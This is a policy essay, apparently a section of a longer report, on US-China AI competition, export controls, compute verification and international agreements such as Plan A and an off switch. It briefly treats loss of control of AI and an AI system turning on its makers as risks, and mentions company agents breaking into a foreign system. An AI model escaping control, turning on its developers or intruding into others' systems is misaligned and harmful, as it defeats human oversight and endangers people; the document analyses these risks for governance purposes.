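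This evidence shows that China is competing for leadership in AI. The evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence is much weaker, and much of the evidence on both sides is more than a year old. But Chinese developers could reach dangerous capabilities while trying only to build better products. American policy could also push China into such a race. If Beijing concludes that Washington is seeking a decisive advantage, it will have a reason to race that it may not have had before.

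### Whether limits at home hand over the lead

Opponents of domestic limits say that if American companies slow down, China will overtake them. This is the hardest objection to answer, because none of the rules for American developers described earlier would bind Chinese developers.

Roussel and colleagues use a model of two states to study when a leader should slow down. Each state chooses to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both states. A pausing state avoids this risk but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, a safe defeat is worth 0. The harm from losing control, C, is measured on the same scale, so C = 3 means that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

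Their formulas give these results when a small difference in capability matters a lot:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Two equally capable states | A leader with an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
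| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the leader pauses alone, it still wins about 62% of the time, because the follower's haste only partly makes up for starting behind. The chance of disaster is then 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race. A leader that is worried enough about losing control is therefore better off pausing, even if its rival doesn't.

A "pause" in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt, since the pausing state can still win. The 15% figure is an assumption based on expert surveys. Each state chooses only once, so the leader can't speed up again when the follower gets close.

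The model also leaves out how much followers learn from the leader, and the AI Futures Project bases its reply on this omission. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to copy or steal. The project therefore estimated in August that China would need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months if American development stopped.

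These two estimates imply that Chinese developers working without new American models would advance at between a third and two thirds of the current American pace. American companies would keep their lead if a limit slowed them but left them above two thirds of their current pace. A complete halt would eliminate the lead in a year. The calculation would not hold if Chinese developers began to automate their own research and sped up sharply.

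Other estimates of the gap vary with what they measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Neither figure includes unreleased models. If the lead is only three months and Chinese developers on their own move at half the American pace, the United States could halt for about six months before they caught up.

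The type of limit also affects how much it slows a rival. During a temporary pause, Chinese developers have no new American model to learn from, but they can keep distilling the ones American companies sell. A release gate protects the American lead better because it keeps a new model away from Chinese developers without slowing the company that built it.

The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. China might also slow down voluntarily, because it too wants AI to be safe. But the US government would need a good estimate of Chinese progress to know when to lift the limit. In the late 1950s the US Air Force greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and companies that dislike a limit would have reason to encourage a similar mistake. The objection is therefore strong against a long halt by one country, but much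 weaker against a moderate slowdown that the government can adjust.

### Chip export controls

A government can also try to protect its lead by slowing the rival directly. American chip controls have changed direction several times. In the autumn of 2025 Washington extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths, which many electronic products require. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

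In January 2026 the United States eased its chip controls. It began to consider licence applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include tests by a third party in the United States and proof of sufficient supply for American customers. On 31 May the Commerce Department confirmed that a licence requirement from 2023 also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as Crowell & Moring explain in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

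Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing controls. In its announcement, BIS mentioned national security and American leadership, but not time for safety research.

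The rule could still delay Chinese developers. By Gan's formula, halving the compute available to them would slow them by about 30%, so they would need 17 months instead of a year to catch up with a halted American industry. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres.

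Those extra months reduce the risk of catastrophe only if American companies use them to be more careful. Without a domestic limit, the controls would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with almost as much reason to race one another as before.

Export controls can also provoke a faster race. Abiri argues that shortages pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less, and cites DeepSeek, which trained a leading model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules. DeepSeek might have done better with stronger chips, so its success doesn't show that the controls failed. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had reduced innovation. But the study covered chip companies, so it is weak evidence of how fast Chinese AI developers would have moved without the controls.

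Export controls probably slow China most in the early years, because it cannot quickly replace the best foreign chips. But each new restriction gives China more reason to build its own. Controls are therefore most useful if the dangerous period comes before China can supply itself. If AI develops more slowly, the United States may have pushed China to make its own chips sooner and lost a means of pressure before needing it.

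Easing and tightening chip export controls within a single year may combine the drawbacks of both policies, because Chinese companies get some of the chips but also learn not to depend on them. Beijing is likely to see any controls as an attempt to win the race if American developers keep working at full speed. If Washington limited its own developers at the same time and stated the conditions for relaxing the controls, it could more credibly present them as a way to make time for safety.

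## Agreements between rival states

Only governments can set a common safety rule across borders, because each can make law for the developers on its own territory. Under an agreement, Washington would limit American companies, Beijing would limit Chinese ones, and each government would check the other's compliance. Export controls can slow Chinese developers, but neither the controls nor an American law can make them follow a safety rule. Companies can promise one another to be careful, but they can break that promise without penalty.

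### What the two sides would need

Most proposed agreements limit compute, because an agreement has to limit something inspectors can count, and they can't count ideas or measure danger directly. A few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, the United States and China, make them. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that these chips are hard to hide partly because most existing ones sit in data centres that use a whole power plant's worth of electricity.

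Each government would still suspect the other of keeping undeclared chips, or of using declared ones for forbidden training. Some checks could begin immediately. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* (2025). Marsh points out that large data centres give off a lot of heat, so American intelligence agencies could find many of them without China's permission or help.

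Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for countries that don't trust each other's hardware. Network taps record the data passing between machines. The data centre commits in advance to a fingerprint of its records, so nobody can alter them later. Inspectors then check a random sample in a sealed-off facility.

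Suppose inspectors check a random 1% of the records. If a forbidden training run fills 500 records, their chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. If it fills only ten, the chance is about 10%. Random checks therefore catch large training runs much more reliably than small ones. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Taps on traffic inside the building are more difficult, and engineers would probably have to introduce them in stages.

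The two sides also need a way to punish cheating without starting a war. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) opposes AI arms control because it expects Beijing to cheat and Washington to comply. Cheating would be harder to hide in the United States, where employees, journalists and courts have much more power to expose it than in China. This is a good argument against an agreement that relies on trust, but a weaker one against an agreement that lets American inspectors monitor Chinese chips.

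### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed design takes the form of a story. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls its proposal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It works roughly as follows:

1. Both governments tell chip companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they do.
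2. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres. The project expects to find 98.5% of them.
3. Each side's auditors monitor the other's data centres, with equipment that would take one to two years to prepare.
4. Companies go on training models there, below a limit on capability that both governments raise at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s the limit stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then use those models, under guard, to work out how to control more advanced ones.

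Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that under the plan each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator writing the rules. The companies would publish their research so that everyone could see what they were doing. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

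China might hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous model. The project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Gan's formula, in which quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, gives a similar answer. With 1.5% of the compute, secret research would run at about 12% of full speed, so an 18-month takeoff would take about 12 years.

Publishing research would help a secret AI project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that such a project could use 38% of the progress made under full publication, compared with 7% if researchers worked in isolation. The co-author accepts this because publication would help outsiders understand the risks far better, and puts the chance that a secret project overtakes AI development under the agreement at around 20%. Readers of the announcement also objected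 that somebody might discover a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. The plan tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but counting chips would be of little use if that effort failed.

The co-author worries more that the agreement will collapse, and cites an estimated chance of about 50% that it will break down or seriously weaken within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026), although that treaty and its predecessors had lasted for decades.

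A collapse of the agreement could leave the world worse off, because both countries would return to the race with far more chips than before. To address this, the plan would put new American data centres in Mongolia, near China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, near the United States, where neither country could defend its own. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its data centres as it left, and both would fall back on a smaller reserve of chips agreed in advance.

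Neither government seems likely to accept this. The threat would also become less believable over time. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by the mid-2030s and AI does most of the work, so destroying the data centres would wreck the economy that supports everyone else.

The politics are at least as difficult as the engineering. In the project's view, China would agree partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. But the United States would have to give up its lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The project's team does not claim the change is likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe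 at about 15% even if it does.

### An off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to stop frontier AI development everywhere. In their terms, the "off switch" is the equipment, law and institutions needed to do this on demand, and the "halt" is the decision to use it. A halt would last until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to resume, which might take decades. People who disagree about whether to halt could still agree to build the off switch.

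The paper rates this approach against three alternatives:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project that races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

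These ratings are judgements by researchers who think building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. The low rating for war seems to depend on the major powers joining willingly, since forcing an unwilling country to halt could start a war.

One draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track chips, limit training and restrict some research. Training runs could use at most 10^24 operations, about 500 times less than the largest runs of 2025 used. Governments would have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of them running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach the training limit,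 so a small hidden cluster would not achieve much.

The 16-chip threshold would cover many universities and small companies. Opponents of Plan A have compared chip tracking to a "global panopticon", but *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison. The complaint is weak against inspections of a few hundred enormous data centres, but stronger against a rule with such a low threshold. The draft concedes that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt the industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule.

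A halt is easier to check than a limit that keeps rising, and if governments also stop the growth of compute, less compute will be available when the halt ends. But a halt may have to last much longer. If an agreement has a 50% chance of failing in each decade, it has a one in eight chance of lasting 30 years. Plan A's co-author considers a full halt worse than Plan A for this reason.

### An inspection agency that controls access to chips

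The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear power aren't diverting material to weapons. An AI counterpart could inspect data centres, or check that each country's own regulator was doing so. Countries that make advanced chips would supply those chips only to members that passed inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines such an agency with a non-proliferation agreement.

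The advantage of this design is its built-in penalty. A country that expelled the inspectors would stop receiving chips, and its existing ones would gradually become obsolete. This could work well with the many countries that can't make their own chips.

Threatening to withhold chips would work less well on the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. China already faces chip controls and is learning to make its own chips, so the threat is losing force. Nobody could easily withhold chips from the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar weakness, because it can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where both countries have a veto. An AI agency could therefore help extend an agreement between the two governments to other countries, but it could hardly replace that agreement.

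### How far apart the rivals are

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager find that rival states can avoid a technology race only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. They also find that the leader can sustain an agreement by sharing technology.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning a race is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster leaves both states with nothing. If they agree to go slowly, there is no disaster and the leader finishes first. But under the agreement, inspectors see some of the leader's secrets, which lowers the value of its win by 10. The follower would get nothing from this agreement, so the leader has to offer it something, such as medicines or civilian AI services. The leader loses as much as the follower gains from whatever it shares, and it can't share more than 30 without helping the follower to overtake it.

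| | Large gap | Medium gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a race ends in disaster | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Follower's chance of winning if there is no disaster | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Value of racing to the leader | 90.3 | 60 | 41.3 |
| Value of racing to the follower | 4.8 | 15 | 33.8 |
| Result | The leader refuses | They agree if the leader shares between 15 and 30 | The follower refuses |

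When the leader is far ahead of the follower, it gets 90.3 from racing and at most 90 from the agreement, so it has no reason to share anything. When the gap is small, the follower wants at least 33.8, which is more than the leader can safely give. When the gap is moderate, both do better with an agreement, but only if the leader shares. Sharing also gives the leader something to withdraw if the follower cheats.

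A bargain becomes possible at all three distances if both governments think a disaster would be as bad as a victory would be good, and so value it at −100 instead of zero. In a close race, racing is then worth only 8.8 to the follower, and the leader can easily offer more. With a large gap, racing is worth 85.3 to the leader and slightly less than zero to the follower, so they can agree without any sharing. Persuading both governments that the danger is real could therefore achieve more than adjusting the size of the American lead.

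### The Baruch Plan

Some people expect agreement to be easiest before both sides have a technology, because neither has yet built an arsenal to give up. The United States sought an early agreement in June 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

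The Soviet Union replied within days that the United States should destroy its bombs first. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Rival states can fail to reach an agreement even when only one of them has the technology. The Baruch Plan of 1946 asked the Soviet Union to stop developing nuclear weapons while it was behind and to let in foreign inspectors. The Americans would keep their bombs in the meantime, and they would always know how to make more. The two governments also saw the gap differently. Some American officials thought the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb, while Soviet leaders had spies in the American project and a programme of their own. Stalin's government may well have refused any plan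 that involved inspections, so the failure doesn't prove that better terms would have succeeded.

The main limits on nuclear weapons came after the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals, beginning with a partial ban on tests in 1963 and limits on missiles in 1972. By 1972 each could count the other's missile silos by satellite without its permission. But in 1967 they also agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither had yet done. The best time for rivals to agree on limits may therefore be before either has the technology, and the worst may be when one has it and the other is close behind.

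Neither the United States nor China has superintelligence, so in that respect their position is closer to that of the superpowers in 1967, when neither had nuclear weapons in orbit, than in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. But nobody expected to make money from bombs in orbit, whereas both countries want advanced AI for their economies. Kokotajlo thinks rivals have a stronger reason to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons, because an AI system could turn on its makers, while nuclear weapons seldom endanger the country that owns them. He would prefer something like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American bomb project.

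### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of frontier US AI companies used the *Pacing the Frontier* letter to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

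The open letter's 1,324 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. The signatories said that competitive pressure discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

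One criticism is that such an effort needs China's cooperation, while American policy, backed by some of the same companies, tries to hold China back. Days before the letter appeared, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned against authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States, and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, denying China chips would also make an agreement harder to verify, because more of China's chips would come from factories that only China controls.

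Chip controls and an agreement with China don't have to conflict. Marsh argues that a larger American lead makes China more interested in a deal, because China expects to lose the race, but makes Washington less interested. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement more likely if Washington wants one and Beijing is hesitating, but less likely if both are already interested. Anyone who supports both policies has to explain what China would have to do to get the chips.

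### The talks of September and November 2026

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that the White House and China's State Council published on the September results. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The texts differ slightly. The White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text promised it "in" November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and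 the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

The best-known result of the November meeting in Shenzhen was an oral agreement on military AI. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's account did include a broader and vaguer statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how human control would work in practice.

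The United States and China reached an earlier understanding in November 2024 on the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with talks about other military uses. Bessent's version would extend the principle to all military decisions, if both governments confirmed it.

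None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI, or lets either country inspect the other. An incident channel could still prevent a war, for example if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese system and Beijing mistook it for an attack. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)).

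### Domestic limits first or an agreement first

In Plan A, the agreement comes before any serious domestic regulation. Weeks after publishing the plan, the AI Futures Project suggested that starting with domestic limits might be better. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it.

The United States could impose domestic limits without any other country's consent, and its auditors would gain experience useful for a later agreement. But unless China follows, the project expects domestic limits to gain a year at most, whereas an agreement could gain years or even decades.

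The United States risks using up its lead before China agrees to anything. In the two-state example, this would narrow the gap from medium to small, where the follower demands more than the leader can safely share. A moderate limit would use up less of the lead than a halt.

A government that insists on an agreement first keeps its lead for the negotiations, but it may wait a long time. Meanwhile, its companies keep racing, and either side can use the other's reluctance as an excuse. Marsh expects every year of delay to make verification harder. If a crisis then forced the two governments to act unprepared, neither could easily confirm that the other's chips were only serving customers. The AI Futures Project warns that they might have to switch off most of their chips, which would cost far more than a domestic pause.

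Much of the preparation for an agreement is the same whether or not Washington regulates at home first. Marsh proposes that the two countries begin with a narrow deal that lets each see the other's progress and verify its large data centres, without limiting either side. The Institute for Progress wants American officials and companies to build one fully verifiable data centre, which could show both governments whether the technology works. Neither step would slow American developers or end their lead, so Washington could take both before deciding whether to regulate first. A narrow deal would expose some secrets but give each government better information about how close its rival was, which the United States and the Soviet Union badly lacked in 1946.
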